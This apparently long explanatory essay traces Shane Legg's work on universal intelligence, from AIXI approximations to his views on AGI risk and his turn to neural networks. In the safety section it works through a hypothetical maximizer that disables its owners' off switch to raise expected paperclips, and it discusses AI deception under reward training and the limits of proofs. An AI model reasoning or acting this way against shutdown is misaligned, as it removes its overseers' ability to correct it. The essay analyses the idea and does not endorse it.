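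Legg shows how to build such a predictor. It needs to contain one number, the count of programs of up to 1,000 bits that produce output forever. The predictor runs all the programs side by side until that many have produced enough symbols, then follows one that matches the data so far. Eventually only the programs that never stop remain, and the predictor makes no more mistakes. The number takes about 1,000 bits to write down, and no short program could calculate it, because otherwise the predictor would be simpler than the previous result allows.

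Legg's last theorem says that many very powerful predictors exist, but no one can prove that any particular one is that powerful. Suppose someone could prove that a particular predictor learns every sequence of up to a million bits. A short program could then go through all possible proofs in order, stop at the first one that establishes this about any predictor, and print that predictor. The program needs only some fixed code and the number one million, which takes about 20 bits, so the predictor would have a short description. But the earlier theorem says that its shortest description must be about a million bits long, so there can be no such proof. Legg estimated that for reasonable choices of mathematical system and reference machine, such proofs become impossible at a complexity of around 1,000 bits. The argument adapts Gregory Chaitin's proof of Gödel's incompleteness theorem, which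 says that any consistent and sufficiently rich system of mathematics leaves some true statements unprovable.

These theorems extend to agents, because an agent has to predict which actions will bring reward. But they rule out less than they seem to, because the sequences that only a complex predictor can learn are also practically impossible to compute. Legg proves that if some program can produce the nth bit of a sequence in fewer than 2ⁿ steps, for all large enough n, then one fixed and simple predictor will learn the sequence. This would include any pattern that a physical process could generate in a reasonable time. However, the simple predictor runs every program of up to n bits for 2ⁿ⁺¹ steps each, so after 100 bits of data, a single prediction takes about 6 × 10⁶⁰ steps.

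Legg inferred that research should aim to efficiently predict sequences that take little computation to generate, though he knew of no good way to characterise such sequences. He also concluded that beyond some point, developing very general prediction algorithms must become "mainly an experimental endeavour". This is a problem for anyone who hopes to prove a very general AI reliable before building it. However, the result rules out proofs of only one extremely strong property, and a designer might be content to prove something weaker. The theorems apply to both neural networks and hand-written programs, so they gave Legg no reason to prefer either.

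### Scaling AIXI down

Hutter's own computable version of AIXI is called AIXItl. Each time it acts, it considers all programs shorter than l bits that take less than t steps to respond. A program might overestimate the reward it will bring, so AIXItl compares only the amounts of reward that the programs can provably achieve, and follows the program with the highest guarantee. This makes AIXItl optimal within its limits of length and time, but even a limit of 100 bits, about a dozen letters of text, allows about 10³⁰ programs. Legg judged that AIXItl, although technically computable, needs "impossibly vast computational resources".

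In 2006, Jan Poland and Hutter built a version of AIXI that played only games with two players and two moves each, and looked only eight rounds ahead. The program learnt simple strategies, which showed that some version of AIXI could run, but Legg thought the games fell well short of what a useful AI would need.

Chapter 6 of the thesis began as another attempt to scale AIXI down and became an improvement to an existing reinforcement learning method. Many reinforcement learning programs keep a table that estimates how much future reward each situation, or state, will lead to. Temporal-difference learning updates the table as the program runs. Say the estimate for a state is 0.40, and the program moves from there, without any reward, to a state with an estimate of 0.80. With a discount factor of 0.9, the first state now appears to be worth 0.9 × 0.80 = 0.72. If the learning rate is 0.1, the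 program moves its old estimate a tenth of the way towards 0.72, to 0.432.

In full, the update for every state s after a move from state x to state y is:

V(s) ← V(s) + α × E(s) × (r + γV(y) − V(x))

V is the estimated value, α the learning rate, r the reward and γ the discount factor. E(s), the eligibility trace, is larger for states that the program has visited recently, so their estimates change more. Someone has to choose α by trial and error, because the estimates never settle if it is too high and learning takes too long if it is too low.

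Hutter and Legg (2008), in *Temporal Difference Updating without a Learning Rate*, replaced α with a formula:

β = 1 / (N(y) − γE(y)) × N(y) / N(s)

N counts the visits to a state, optionally giving old visits less weight. To derive the formula, they wrote down the squared difference between the estimated and actual future reward, found the estimates that minimise it, and used the current estimate in place of rewards that hadn't arrived yet. The second fraction compares how often the program has visited the two states. If it has visited y 100 times and s only 10 times, the fraction equals 10, and the estimate for s moves quickly towards the better-established estimate for y. Legg admitted that he had no clear intuition for the first fraction. The derivation came from Hutter's unpublished handwritten notes. Legg chose the most promising rule from them and tested it.

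Legg's first test was a random walk along a line of 21 states, with a reward of 1 at one end, −1 at the other, and a jump back to the middle after either. The new rule learnt faster than the standard one and finished with more accurate estimates. With a fixed learning rate, the standard rule's error was lowest after about 4,000 steps and then grew. On a line of 51 states, Legg could find no fixed rate that made the standard rule competitive. Rates that shrank over time brought it much closer, but the new rule still did better. When he changed the rewards every 5,000 steps, the new rule did well overall but poorly in one stretch, and he couldn't explain why.

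Legg also built the rule into two standard reinforcement learning algorithms, Sarsa and Q-learning, and tested them on a 7-by-10 grid where a wind pushes the agent off course. Despite considerable tuning, he couldn't get standard Sarsa to a final score above 5.0. His version of Sarsa beat that by the end of the run, though it started a little more slowly and took 1.7 times as much computing per step. The gain over standard Q-learning was modest.

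This was a small contribution to reinforcement learning. All the tests were on small problems with a separate table entry for each state, and Legg had no proof that the estimates converge to the right values. He also wrote that the equations no longer looked much like AIXI. In his final chapter he listed this rule, AIXItl, the matrix games and several related projects, and concluded that "none come close" to the power of the ideal. He suspected that a breakthrough would more likely come from the opposite direction, when someone discovered an efficient algorithm that predicted many kinds of sequence. Its successes would then show which kinds of complexity matter in practice.

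### An AIXI that plays Pac-Man

The most successful agent based on AIXI appeared a year after the thesis. In *A Monte-Carlo AIXI Approximation*, Veness, Ng and colleagues (2009), including Hutter, described an agent usually called MC-AIXI-CTW. They treated AIXI as a definition of ideal behaviour that could guide the design of algorithms, and replaced each half of it with a method a desktop computer could run.

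For prediction, they replaced the mixture of all programs with a mixture of prediction suffix trees. A suffix tree predicts the next bit from the most recent bits. One tree might use only the last bit, while another also uses the bit before it whenever the last one is 0. For each pattern of recent bits, the tree counts what came next. If 0 has followed a pattern a times and 1 has followed it b times, the tree gives a probability of (b + ½) / (a + b + 1) that the next bit is 1. With three zeros and five ones, that is 5.5/9, or about 0.61. A tree whose shape takes g bits to describe gets a weight of 2^(−g), so simpler trees count for more, as simpler programs do in AIXI. The number of possible trees is enormous, but a technique called context tree weighting (the CTW in the name) calculates the exact mixture in time proportional to the depth of the trees. In the experiments, the trees went back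 between 32 and 96 bits.

For planning, the agent samples possible futures from its model instead of going through all of them. This is Monte Carlo tree search, a method that was already working well in computer Go. The agent simulates a few hundred or a few thousand futures before each move and averages the rewards. To decide which move to simulate next, it gives each one a score of

average reward + C × √(log T / Tₐ)

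where the average is scaled to lie between 0 and 1, T is the number of simulations so far from this position, and Tₐ is the number that tried move a. The second term is large for moves that the agent has rarely tried, and the constant C sets how much this matters. Most of the simulations therefore go to promising moves, but no move is ignored for good.

Veness and colleagues tested the agent on eight small problems and a version of Pac-Man, without giving it the rules for any of them. The table shows the resources it needed for near-optimal play in the eight small problems, and its average reward per turn, which can't be compared across problems.

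| Problem | Turns of experience | Simulations per move | Seconds per move | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-dimensional maze | 5,000 | 250 | 0.1 | 0.50 |
| Cheese maze | 2,500 | 500 | 0.5 | 1.28 |
| Tiger | 25,000 | 25,000 | 10.6 | 1.12 |
| Extended tiger | 50,000 | 25,000 | 12.6 | 3.97 |
| 4 × 4 grid | 25,000 | 500 | 0.3 | 0.24 |
| Noughts and crosses | 500,000 | 2,500 | 4.1 | 0.60 |
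| Biased rock-paper-scissors | 10,000 | 5,000 | 2.5 | 0.25 |
| Kuhn poker (three cards) | 5,000,000 | 250 | 0.1 | 0.06 |

In noughts and crosses, the opponent moved at random and a win was worth 2. A win takes at least three moves, so the average reward per move could not exceed 0.67, and the agent's 0.60 was close to that limit. In Kuhn poker, the best possible average against the opponent's strategy is 1/18, or about 0.056, and the agent's score matched this after rounding. The agent did at least as well as two earlier general-purpose learners, U-Tree and Active-LZ, in every comparison Veness and colleagues made. But it needed half a million moves to master noughts and crosses, even against an opponent that moved at random.

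The extended tiger problem shows what planning adds. The agent sits in front of two doors, with a tiger behind one and gold behind the other. It can listen for the tiger only while sitting and can open a door only while standing, so it must act in the right order. Its average reward per turn was 3.97 with the full search and −0.97 with a cruder planner that compared only first moves, each followed by random play. In most of the other problems the two planners scored about the same, probably because those problems depended more on learning an accurate model than on planning several steps ahead.

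Pac-Man was much harder, with about 10⁶⁰ possible states. The agent couldn't see the whole maze, and each turn it received only 16 bits about nearby walls, food and ghosts. It learnt to avoid walls, find food and run from ghosts. It didn't learn to chase the ghosts after eating a power pill, and it sometimes behaved erratically in long empty corridors. Its score kept improving with more experience and more simulations.

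Veness and colleagues acknowledged two limitations. A suffix tree of limited depth can't capture most of the patterns in the world, and they thought it unrealistic to expect the agent to handle real images or sound. The agent also lost AIXI's built-in ability to judge when exploration is worthwhile, because it looked only 2 to 12 turns ahead and many discoveries become useful later than that. So they had to make it choose random moves during training, at least nine times out of ten at the start.

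The search works with any model that assigns probabilities to the next observation, so a neural network could have replaced the trees. Veness and colleagues chose trees because trees let them compute the mixture exactly and prove results about it.

### Neural networks as approximate Solomonoff predictors

Data compression later connected AIXI to neural networks. A good predictor can compress a file, because a code can use short labels for likely symbols and long ones for unlikely symbols. A symbol with probability p needs about −log₂ p bits, so a letter that the predictor gives a probability of ½ needs 1 bit, and one that it gives 1/1,024 needs 10. As *Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly* (2024) explains, training a language model (a network that predicts text) minimises the average number of bits per symbol. Training a model to predict text is therefore the same as training it to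 compress text.

The idea is much older than today's models. *Context Scaling is No Free Lunch* (2026) traces it from Claude Shannon's work in 1948 to the Hutter Prize, which Hutter set up in 2006 for compressing text from Wikipedia. Geoffrey Hinton and Drew van Camp applied description length to neural networks in 1993, and Legg's thesis describes prediction and compression as two ways of looking at one problem. The field still lacked evidence that a large network could compress many kinds of data well. Grégoire Delétang and colleagues provided some in *Language Modeling Is Compression* (2023), which showed experimentally that language models work as general-purpose compressors.

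This doesn't make a language model a close approximation to Solomonoff induction. Kolmogorov complexity counts the whole program that reproduces the data, and for a language model that includes the network. A network with ten billion weights of two bytes each takes 20 gigabytes, so using it to compress a one-gigabyte file saves nothing. Tests of pretrained networks usually leave out the network's size. They show that the network has learnt regularities that carry over to new data, but not that it has found the shortest description.

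In *Learning Universal Predictors*, Grau-Moya, Genewein and colleagues (2024), all at Google DeepMind, tried to train networks to imitate Solomonoff induction directly. Hutter was one of the lead authors. They trained the networks on the outputs of random programs. If you feed coin tosses to a universal machine as its program, a particular program of ℓ bits comes up with probability 2^(−ℓ), which is exactly its weight in Solomonoff's mixture. The machine's outputs are therefore samples from the mixture, and a network that learns to predict them perfectly will make the same predictions as Solomonoff induction. In practice the programs have to be short and stop after a fixed number of steps, so the target is a computable approximation.

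Most random programs are uninteresting. Grau-Moya and colleagues found that favouring certain programs could make interesting ones 137 times as common, and they proved that under mild conditions this is equivalent to switching to a different universal machine. Choosing a network's training data is therefore a version of choosing a reference machine, which is a major problem for universal intelligence.

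Larger networks made better predictions, and large transformers (the type of network behind today's language models) trained on the output of random programs did well on other tasks. Another experiment used data from randomly chosen suffix trees, for which context tree weighting gives the best possible predictions. The largest transformers and LSTMs (an older type of network with a built-in memory) matched it, having learnt from examples to make the predictions that MC-AIXI-CTW calculates by a hand-written method.

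The theoretical guarantee assumes that the network can represent the ideal predictor and that training will find it, and Grau-Moya and colleagues call these assumptions unrealistic. A trained network is also a program, so by Legg's theorem there is some computable sequence that it fails to predict. *Approximate Solomonoff Induction* (2026) examines how robust such learnt predictors are.

All of this concerns prediction, but a newer proposal called Self-AIXI deals with planning. According to *Universal AI maximizes Variational Empowerment* (2025), a Self-AIXI agent learns to predict its own behaviour and uses that prediction to judge what each action will lead to, instead of searching through every sequence of future actions. Under suitable assumptions, its performance converges to AIXI's, provided it explores enough. Its method is closer than AIXI's to how reinforcement learning with neural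 networks usually works, since a trained network can suggest a good move without an exhaustive search. But Self-AIXI is also an idealised agent rather than a working program.

This work came too late to explain a bet that Legg made around 2009. He could have reasoned then that a good enough network would approximate Solomonoff's predictor, since his thesis covered the link between prediction and compression, but the experiments came about fourteen years later. The AIXI approximation that worked at the time used suffix trees. In December 2010, after DeepMind was founded, Veness and colleagues were still proposing to improve it with deeper trees, richer logical rules and more processors.

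## Why did Legg think superhuman machines were dangerous, and how did he hope to make them safe?

Legg argued that powerful algorithms could be dangerous in the final section of his thesis, "Is building intelligent machines a good idea?", which takes up about two pages and contains no equations. His theorems about prediction limit what anyone can prove about a powerful algorithm, but they don't show that one would be dangerous.

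### The argument in the thesis

Legg first argued that machines could become more intelligent than people. Some people object that the brain has a mysterious ingredient that no machine could have. He called this a form of vitalism, the old belief that living things run on something beyond physics. If the brain is a machine, he argued, it is very unlikely to be the best one possible. It runs on about 25 watts, while a large supercomputer of the time used 10 megawatts, or 400,000 times as much. Signals travel at up to 75 metres per second in the brain and about 4 million times faster in the wires of a microchip. One machine could also copy its knowledge directly to another, without years of schooling. None of this proved that people would manage to build such a machine, and Legg claimed only that it wasn't obvious every approach would fail.

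The rest of the argument goes like this:

1. People dominate life on earth because of their intelligence, since other animals are bigger, stronger and faster.
2. Once somebody demonstrates general intelligence in a machine, somebody will soon build a much larger and more powerful one. Designing machines is itself an intellectual task, so a machine that far surpassed people at all such tasks could design even better machines. The mathematician I. J. Good predicted this "intelligence explosion" in 1965.
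3. A superintelligent machine could, by definition, achieve a vast range of goals in a wide range of environments. It would come close to having absolute power.
4. Power is neither good nor evil in itself, but "power amplifies intention". The machine could therefore bring enormous prosperity or a disaster.
5. Societies settle moral questions slowly. They debated racial and gender equality for centuries, and many places still don't accept them. If people wait until superintelligent machines seem imminent, they will have too little time to think, so they should start now even if the probability is small.

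Most of this would make sense to someone who had never heard of AIXI. Good published his prediction more than thirty years before Hutter devised the theory. The case for starting early rests on ordinary prudence about a small chance of an enormous loss. Legg also named people outside the AIXI tradition who had warned about advanced AI, including Sun Microsystems co-founder Bill Joy and the astronomer Martin Rees.

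The definition of intelligence matters only for the claim about absolute power. If intelligence is the ability to achieve goals in many environments, then a more intelligent machine is a more powerful one, and Legg doesn't need a separate argument that it could act effectively. The informal, one-sentence definition is enough. The formula would weaken the claim, because a machine could score well by mastering trivial patterns and still be helpless in the real world, while a version of AIXI that avoids reward would get the worst possible score despite being just as capable as AIXI.

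The formula doesn't support an intelligence explosion either. AIXI is already at the top of the scale, so it has no room to improve. In his 2011 interview, Legg said that even theoretically optimal algorithms might get strongly diminishing returns from extra computing power. He said nobody knew whether self-improvement would be very fast or impossible.

The biggest gap in the argument is that Legg doesn't explain where the bad intention would come from. He took the line about power from Lord Acton's remark that absolute power corrupts absolutely, though he thought the remark might be too pessimistic about human nature. That suggests he had the machine's owners in mind, but a reader could equally take the intention to be the machine's own. He never says that a machine would tend to have bad goals, or that maximising reward leads to harm.

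In the reinforcement learning framework Legg used, the same agent will pursue whatever earns reward, so we can't infer its goals from its ability. He could have made this point in reply to a commenter on Wood's report of the Halloween talk, who observed that very intelligent people are usually good and thought a superintelligent machine would probably be reluctant to harm its "stupid parents". In *Reply to AIRisk*, Bill Hibbard, another writer on superintelligence, describes reinforcement learning as a framework that separates an AI's motives from its means of achieving them, and cites Legg and Hutter among the researchers who use it. This separation means that a very intelligent machine could have terrible goals, but not that it is likely to have them.

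### Would a maximizer be dangerous whatever its goal?

People who reason about utility maximizers have a way to fill this gap. In 2008 the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that AIs with very different goals would share certain "basic drives" (summarised in Goertzel and Pitt, 2012, *Nine Ways to Bias Open-Source AGI Toward Friendliness*). Yudkowsky gave a short version in an exchange published by Econlib (2016), using the example of a machine that maximises the number of paperclips. The machine could turn the atoms in people's bodies into paperclips, so it has a reason to harm them even though it doesn't hate them. It also has reasons to improve itself, gain control of resources and persuade its programmers that it is friendly. These are called instrumental goals, because the machine pursues them only as a means to its final goal.

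For example, suppose a machine can make 100 paperclips a day for ten days, but there is a 20 per cent chance that its owners will switch it off before it starts. Disabling the switch would take one of those days. If the machine leaves the switch alone, it can expect to make 0.8 × 1,000 = 800 paperclips. If it disables the switch, it can expect to make 900, so it does. The result would be the same if it made stamps or doses of vaccine.

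This argument does start from utility maximization. For it to hold, the machine must compare all its options by their expected results, including tampering with the switch, and its scoring must leave out its owners' wish to be able to turn it off. A machine that never considered touching the switch, or that gave enough weight to what its owners wanted, would behave differently, so the conclusion depends on how closely a real machine resembles a maximizer.

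Legg was in a good position to make this argument. An AIXI that expected reward every day would have the same reason to protect itself, provided its model of the world included the switch. Yet he based the warning in his thesis on power and left out instrumental goals. A two-page discussion can't cover everything he believed, and he had read Yudkowsky's work. But the fear he published in 2008 didn't depend on the utility-maximizer frame, so someone who thought AI would look nothing like AIXI could have shared it.

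It may also be older than most of the work in the thesis. In *Shane Legg (DeepMind Founder)*, Legg told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that he had known Dario Amodei, who later co-founded the AI company Anthropic, since about 2005, and that they had talked on and off about AGI safety.

### How likely and how sudden?

In the 2011 interview, Legg called AI his number one risk for the century. When asked how likely badly done AI was to cause human extinction, he said it depended on the time span. He thought humans would probably die out eventually, with technology likely playing a part, but dying out within a year of human-level AI was very different from dying out within a million years. He put the chance of extinction within a year at "Maybe 5%, maybe 50%", and added that he didn't think anybody had a good estimate.

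The question assumed that somebody had built the AI badly, and Legg didn't say whether his answer kept that assumption, so it would be wrong to quote it as a forecast that AI had up to a 50 per cent chance of killing everyone. If he did keep it, the overall risk would be lower. With a 40 per cent chance of badly done AI, for example, the range would fall to 2 to 20 per cent, even before allowing for the chance that nobody builds human-level AI. His answer does show that he took the danger seriously and had no precise model of it.

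He thought prolonged human suffering was much less likely. He believed a superintelligent machine that decided to get rid of people would do so efficiently, and he didn't expect anyone to design one to maximise suffering.

Legg also disagreed with Good about how human-level AI would become superhuman. He suspected that the people who had built a human-level AGI, and understood how it worked, would scale it up to something significantly superhuman. The machine would probably start to improve itself only after that. This matters for safety because it leaves people in charge for longer. They could stop to run tests or refuse to build the larger version, which they couldn't do if a machine rewrote itself overnight.

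His 2009 Halloween talk suggests that they might not use the opportunity. In the scenario that Wood reports, many research groups are working on AGI by the early 2020s, on desktop computers that perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second. Some of them get promising results and gain access to supercomputers a thousand times faster. Wood himself concludes that superintelligence might then appear suddenly, with unpredictable results. The researchers only need to run their existing program on a bigger computer, so no machine has to redesign itself.

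Legg ended the talk with the problem of Friendly AI, Yudkowsky's name for an AI designed from the start to keep goals that are good for people. He expected that there would still be no practical theory of it at that point.

### Can anyone prove that an AI is friendly?

Legg had doubts about Friendly AI well before that talk. Goertzel and Pitt cite two pieces Legg wrote in 2006 about formalising friendliness. Around that time he also sketched a proof that nobody could prove a powerful AI to be friendly.

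As a later reader understood the sketch, Gödel's incompleteness theorem rules out proving that an AI is powerful, and so rules out proving that it is both powerful and safe. The argument resembles the theorem about predictors in *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?*, where Legg wrote that incompleteness limits the mathematical study of "intelligent systems in general". But the sketch turned out to be unsound. One way around the obstacle is to assume the machine is powerful and prove only that it is safe under that assumption. The published theorem doesn't rule out such a proof.

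Safety might not require a proof. Bridge engineers calculate the load a bridge will carry and design it to bear perhaps one and a half times as much. They don't prove that the bridge can't fall, but people are right to trust it. Building a similar margin into an intelligent machine is harder, because the machine might find a way around whatever limits its designers set.

The mathematics of universal intelligence seems to have influenced Legg's views on safety. He worked on the most abstract utility maximizer and came to doubt that proofs could make superhuman machines safe. Critics who blame the utility-maximizer frame for the search for proofs wouldn't predict this.

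Legg and Yudkowsky argued about how to build AGI safely in the autumn of 2008, in the comments on Yudkowsky's blog post *The Magnitude of His Own Folly* (2008). Legg understood Yudkowsky's plan as finding an extremely robust solution to Friendly AI before building a powerful AGI. He objected that people who worked on friendliness without a concrete AGI design would probably miss important things. He also thought that solving friendliness would take longer than building the first powerful AGI, so a group that insisted on doing it first would probably lose the race.

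Vladimir Nesov, another commenter, replied that there was no point in arriving sooner unless you knew that your plan led to a good outcome. Yudkowsky said that Friendly AI research was a kind of AGI research in which the unstable designs had already been ruled out, and that friendliness was not a separate module to attach to an AI. He complained that AGI researchers wanted to go ahead without understanding some basic problems that looked to him like "automatic killers".

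Legg answered that this didn't change his point, because Yudkowsky's group was one small team among many and was trying to solve a harder version of the problem with fewer of the available methods. If somebody else was likely to build AGI first, the group's work was unlikely to affect the future.

Each side had found a real weakness in the other's plan. Even a perfect safety theory does no good if another group has already built a dangerous machine, and a group that wins the race may have built a dangerous machine itself. A later commenter suggested that one group's solution to friendliness might be combined with another group's AGI, so the safety group wouldn't have to win. This works only if the solution fits a design that the safety group has never seen.

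### Funding several teams

In August 2009 Legg proposed his own strategy in a blog post, *Funding safe AGI*. As an outsider, he had the impression that the Singularity Institute considered AGI so dangerous that only one centrally coordinated project, aiming at a provably correct system, had any hope of producing safe AGI. He compared this to betting on a single, heavily constrained horse and thought it was almost certain to fail.

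He preferred a parent organisation that would work like a venture capital company for AGI. It would back several promising teams, drop those that made no progress and replace them with teams that had new ideas. It would develop general ideas about safety in the background. When one team began to make serious progress, the organisation would concentrate on making that team's design as safe as possible.

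Backing several teams raises the chance that at least one of them builds AGI. In an invented example where each of ten teams has an independent 10 per cent chance, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 65 per cent. Safety researchers would also have a real design to study by the time their work mattered most.

The same numbers can also be used to argue against the plan, because funding more teams makes it more likely that somebody builds AGI before anyone knows how to make it safe. Legg believed other groups would soon build AGI anyway, in which case the extra teams would add little danger and give careful people a better chance of being first. But if AGI would otherwise be decades away, the plan would bring the danger closer.

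The plan also assumes that researchers can make a design safe at a late stage. Yudkowsky disagreed, and in Open Philanthropy's *A conversation about MIRI strategy* (2014) he was still arguing that safety researchers couldn't simply hand over their results late in an AGI project. If the leading team's system has no identifiable place for specifying a goal, safety researchers might have to ask the team to start again with a different design, just when it has the most to lose by stopping.

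When the 2011 interviewer asked whether people should work out how to make AI provably friendly before they tried to build AGI, Legg called it a chicken-and-egg problem. Researchers didn't agree on what intelligence was, how to measure it or how a human-level AI would work, so it was hard to say how to make one safe. He thought some theoretical questions were worth studying, but without "a concrete and grounded understanding of AGI" he expected any abstract analysis to be very shaky. Although he had spent his doctorate on a formal theory of intelligence and its measurement, he evidently didn't think he could learn from AIXI how a real AGI would work.

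Legg said that reducing the risk needed much more money, but that the bigger obstacle was cultural. Serious study of the subject, he said, would stay on the fringe until researchers expected AGI within their lifetimes. He later told Patel that the first person DeepMind hired for AGI safety, in about 2013, had already published on the subject but would work on it only part-time, for fear that giving up his other research would damage his career. But Legg also warned in 2011 that by the time mainstream researchers began to worry, large companies or governments might secretly panic and start an arms race.

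### Teaching a machine to reason about ethics

By 2023, when he spoke to Patel, Legg had a more definite idea of what a safe AGI would be like. He thought a really capable system had to be ethical from the start, and that trying to contain or limit it was "probably not a winning strategy".

Legg wanted an AI to make every decision the way a sensible person makes a hard moral one. Instead of doing the first thing that comes to mind, she lists her options, works out what would probably happen if she chose each one, judges the results by her values and picks the best. To do the same, an AI would need an accurate model of the world, a good understanding of people and of ethics, and reliable reasoning.

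He contrasted this with the usual way of training language models, which rewards good answers and discourages bad ones so that the model's first response improves. He agreed that this helped, but said a model can respond in so many ways that training corrects its behaviour only at scattered points. He compared the process to trying to train yourself out of a bad habit.

Legg's proposal has much the same structure as AIXI, with a judgement about ethics in place of the sum of rewards. Such a system need not be strictly a utility maximizer, because its ethical principles could include rules that no good outcome justifies breaking. But it is close to the picture that critics of the utility-maximizer frame object to, and Legg was applying it to systems built from neural networks.

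Patel objected that understanding ethics is different from acting on it. A model that has read Mao's books also understands Maoist ethics, so something has to make it follow the right principles. Legg answered that society and ethicists should choose the principles, developers should specify them to the system, and people should check that it follows them at least as consistently as a group of human experts would. He also thought that a system which based all its decisions on good values would keep those values, because undermining them would be inconsistent. But by the same logic of instrumental goals, a machine has a reason to protect whatever goals it has, including bad ones, which makes mistakes harder to correct.

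Patel then asked whether rewarding a system for appearing ethical might train it to deceive people. Legg agreed that reinforcement had "some dangerous aspects" and thought checking how the system reasons was more robust. He wanted people to question it at length about ethics before release and to keep examining its decisions and reasoning afterwards.

These checks work only if the reasoning people see actually determines what the system does. People must also be able to follow that reasoning, which gets harder as the system becomes more capable than they are. Legg saw promise in Deliberative Dialogue, a DeepMind project led by Geoffrey Irving in which people, with help from AI, judge a kind of debate about what an agent should do. This might let people supervise a system that knows more than they do, but only if the debate reveals the mistakes that matter.

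Patel also asked about fixed safety standards that a developer would have to meet at each level of capability or else slow down. Legg thought the idea was sensible but hard to make concrete. He said DeepMind had been thinking about similar things, and he encouraged people to work on the problem.

When Patel asked whether DeepMind had done more for safety or for capabilities, Legg said it was hard to judge. He thought DeepMind's safety group had given the subject some credibility. He accepted that the company had "maybe" accelerated capabilities a bit, but he believed much of the same progress would have happened before long without it.

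## Why did Legg bet on neural networks?

In June 2008, when the University of Lugano accepted his thesis, Legg had no favourite method for building a general AI. Eighteen months later he guessed that neural networks and similar models would do the work of the brain's cortex. When he explained his thinking in 2009, he emphasised what he had learnt about the brain, but in 2023 he talked about the growth of computing power and data and said that events had matched the ideas in his thesis.

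### Three routes in the thesis

In section 7.2 of the thesis, Legg described three ways in which people might develop intelligent machines: theory, brain simulation and artificial evolution.

The theoretical route meant either finding a practical version of AIXI, which nobody had managed, or making a breakthrough in some other technique. Neural networks were one of more than a dozen candidates, alongside Bayesian networks (a way of representing how uncertain facts depend on one another) and reasoning engines. Legg thought breakthroughs were too rare and unpredictable for anyone to say how likely they were.

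He gave brain simulation the most space. He argued that people could simulate a brain without understanding it, provided they copied its basic units accurately and connected them properly. They could also leave out much of the brain. Even the cerebellum, one of its largest parts, seemed unnecessary, since people without one can still think and feel normally. The important part was the neocortex, the outer sheet that handles vision, language and planning, together with the thalamus and the hippocampus.

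The neocortex has much the same six layers everywhere, although its regions do different jobs. Legg took this as a sign that a single learning mechanism adapts to whatever input it gets. When experimenters rewired newborn ferrets so that the visual and auditory regions received each other's signals, each region learnt to process its new input. In people blind from birth, the visual cortex can help with reading braille. If one mechanism does all this, an AI designer might need only one learning method for sight, speech and planning.

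Legg also estimated how much computing power a simulation would need. A human cortex has about 10¹⁴ synapses (connections between neurons), and neurons can fire about 100 times a second, which gives 10¹⁶ operations a second. The fastest supercomputer in 2008 could do 10¹⁵. Legg expected a powerful enough machine within ten years, even if his estimate was 100 times too low.

He suggested using universal intelligence as the measure for selecting which candidates survive in artificial evolution, starting with trivial problems and adding harder ones. He didn't know whether the candidates should be neural networks or programs in some language. Networks of neurons had worked in nature, but something closer to ordinary code might be more efficient on a computer. He also suggested combining two of the routes by starting with a rough model of the neocortex and using evolution to tune it.

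Legg didn't choose between the routes. His discussion of the neocortex comes closest to his later bet on neural networks, but it was about copying the brain's own learning mechanism. In 2009 he expected machine learning to provide a substitute for that mechanism.

### "Ripe for a revolution"

Legg was more enthusiastic about neural networks in Jonathan Despres's *Interview with Shane Legg*, which appears undated on a fan wiki. When Despres asked about his goals for the next decade, Legg said there had been good progress with recurrent neural networks over the previous five years. He thought the area was "ripe for a revolution" and hoped to take part in it.

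A recurrent network feeds some of its own earlier activity back in with each new input, which gives it a memory. A program playing noughts and crosses doesn't need one, because the board shows everything relevant, but a robot that has just walked past a door needs some record of the door to go back to it.

Legg probably gave the interview in 2008 or 2009, because he referred to his thesis and used "the next decade" to mean the 2010s. He listed his interests as cognitive bias in financial markets, temporal-difference learning, neural networks for prediction and control, and AI safety. He didn't mention neuroscience, which was one of his main interests by December 2009. So he may have given the interview before spending much time among neuroscientists, in which case they can't have been the original source of his interest in neural networks.

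### The brain as a design for AGI

When Legg wrote *Tick, tock, tick, tock… BING* in December 2009, he was working under Peter Dayan at University College London's Gatsby Computational Neuroscience Unit. He wrote that the brain was "a fairly sensible looking AGI design". The brain builds increasingly abstract descriptions of what it perceives and does, it has a more precise system for timing movements, and a reinforcement learning system underlies both.

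Legg was most confident about the reinforcement learning. The brain seemed to use a form of temporal-difference learning, the method he had tried to improve in his thesis. The error that drives the method's updates, r + γV(y) − V(x), measures how much better or worse things went than expected. In the 1990s, Dayan and other researchers argued that dopamine-releasing brain cells signal this error.

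For example, a monkey sees a light and then gets juice worth 1. At first the light has a value of 0, so when the juice arrives the error is 1 + 0 − 0 = 1, and the dopamine cells fire. After many repetitions the light has a value of 1 (ignoring the discount). The error is now 0 + 1 − 0 = 1 when the light unexpectedly comes on and 1 + 0 − 1 = 0 when the juice follows, so the cells fire at the light and not at the juice. If the juice doesn't come, the error is 0 + 0 − 1 = −1, and the cells fire less than usual.

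Researchers hadn't settled which version of temporal-difference learning the brain uses, and Legg cited evidence for three. But when he asked leading experts whether they would understand the system within ten years, they said they already had a good idea of how it worked. He made the same point in his Halloween talk, where, according to Wood, he described genetically modified mice that let researchers switch parts of the system on and off.

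The cortex was a much harder problem. Legg expected neuroscientists working on it to be of little use to AGI designers for at least five years. A detailed wiring diagram wouldn't explain much, and even if researchers could watch the cortex at work, they would still have to make sense of what they saw. So he looked to machine learning instead. He guessed that within ten years it would produce models good enough to "essentially fill the role of cortex" in an AGI. He named four promising lines of work:

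- deep belief networks
- temporal graphical models, which assign probabilities to sequences of events
- liquid computation, which feeds inputs into a fixed recurrent network and trains only the part that reads its activity
- slow feature analysis, which looks for things that change slowly, such as the identity of an object as it moves

He hoped to spend most of 2010 studying this area and expected to have a clearer view afterwards.

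### How deep belief networks learn

In the 1980s, researchers hoped to train neural networks with many layers to recognise speech and objects. The results were disappointing, according to the abstract of a 2007 Google talk on HN Theater, because there were never enough labelled examples and deep networks learnt much too slowly. In 2006, Geoffrey Hinton and two colleagues introduced deep belief networks, which were trained one layer at a time. These networks learnt to generate data resembling their examples instead of predicting labels, so they could use unlabelled data, which is much easier to get.

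Each layer starts out as a restricted Boltzmann machine, which has a set of visible units (the pixels of an image, for example) and a set of hidden units. Every visible unit connects to every hidden unit, but there are no connections within a set. When the machine receives an image, hidden unit j switches on with probability

P(hⱼ = 1) = 1 / (1 + e^(−bⱼ − Σᵢ vᵢwᵢⱼ))

where vᵢ is 1 if pixel i is on and 0 if it's off, wᵢⱼ is the weight between pixel i and unit j, and bⱼ sets how readily the unit switches on. The hidden units then produce a reconstruction of the image by the same rule in reverse.

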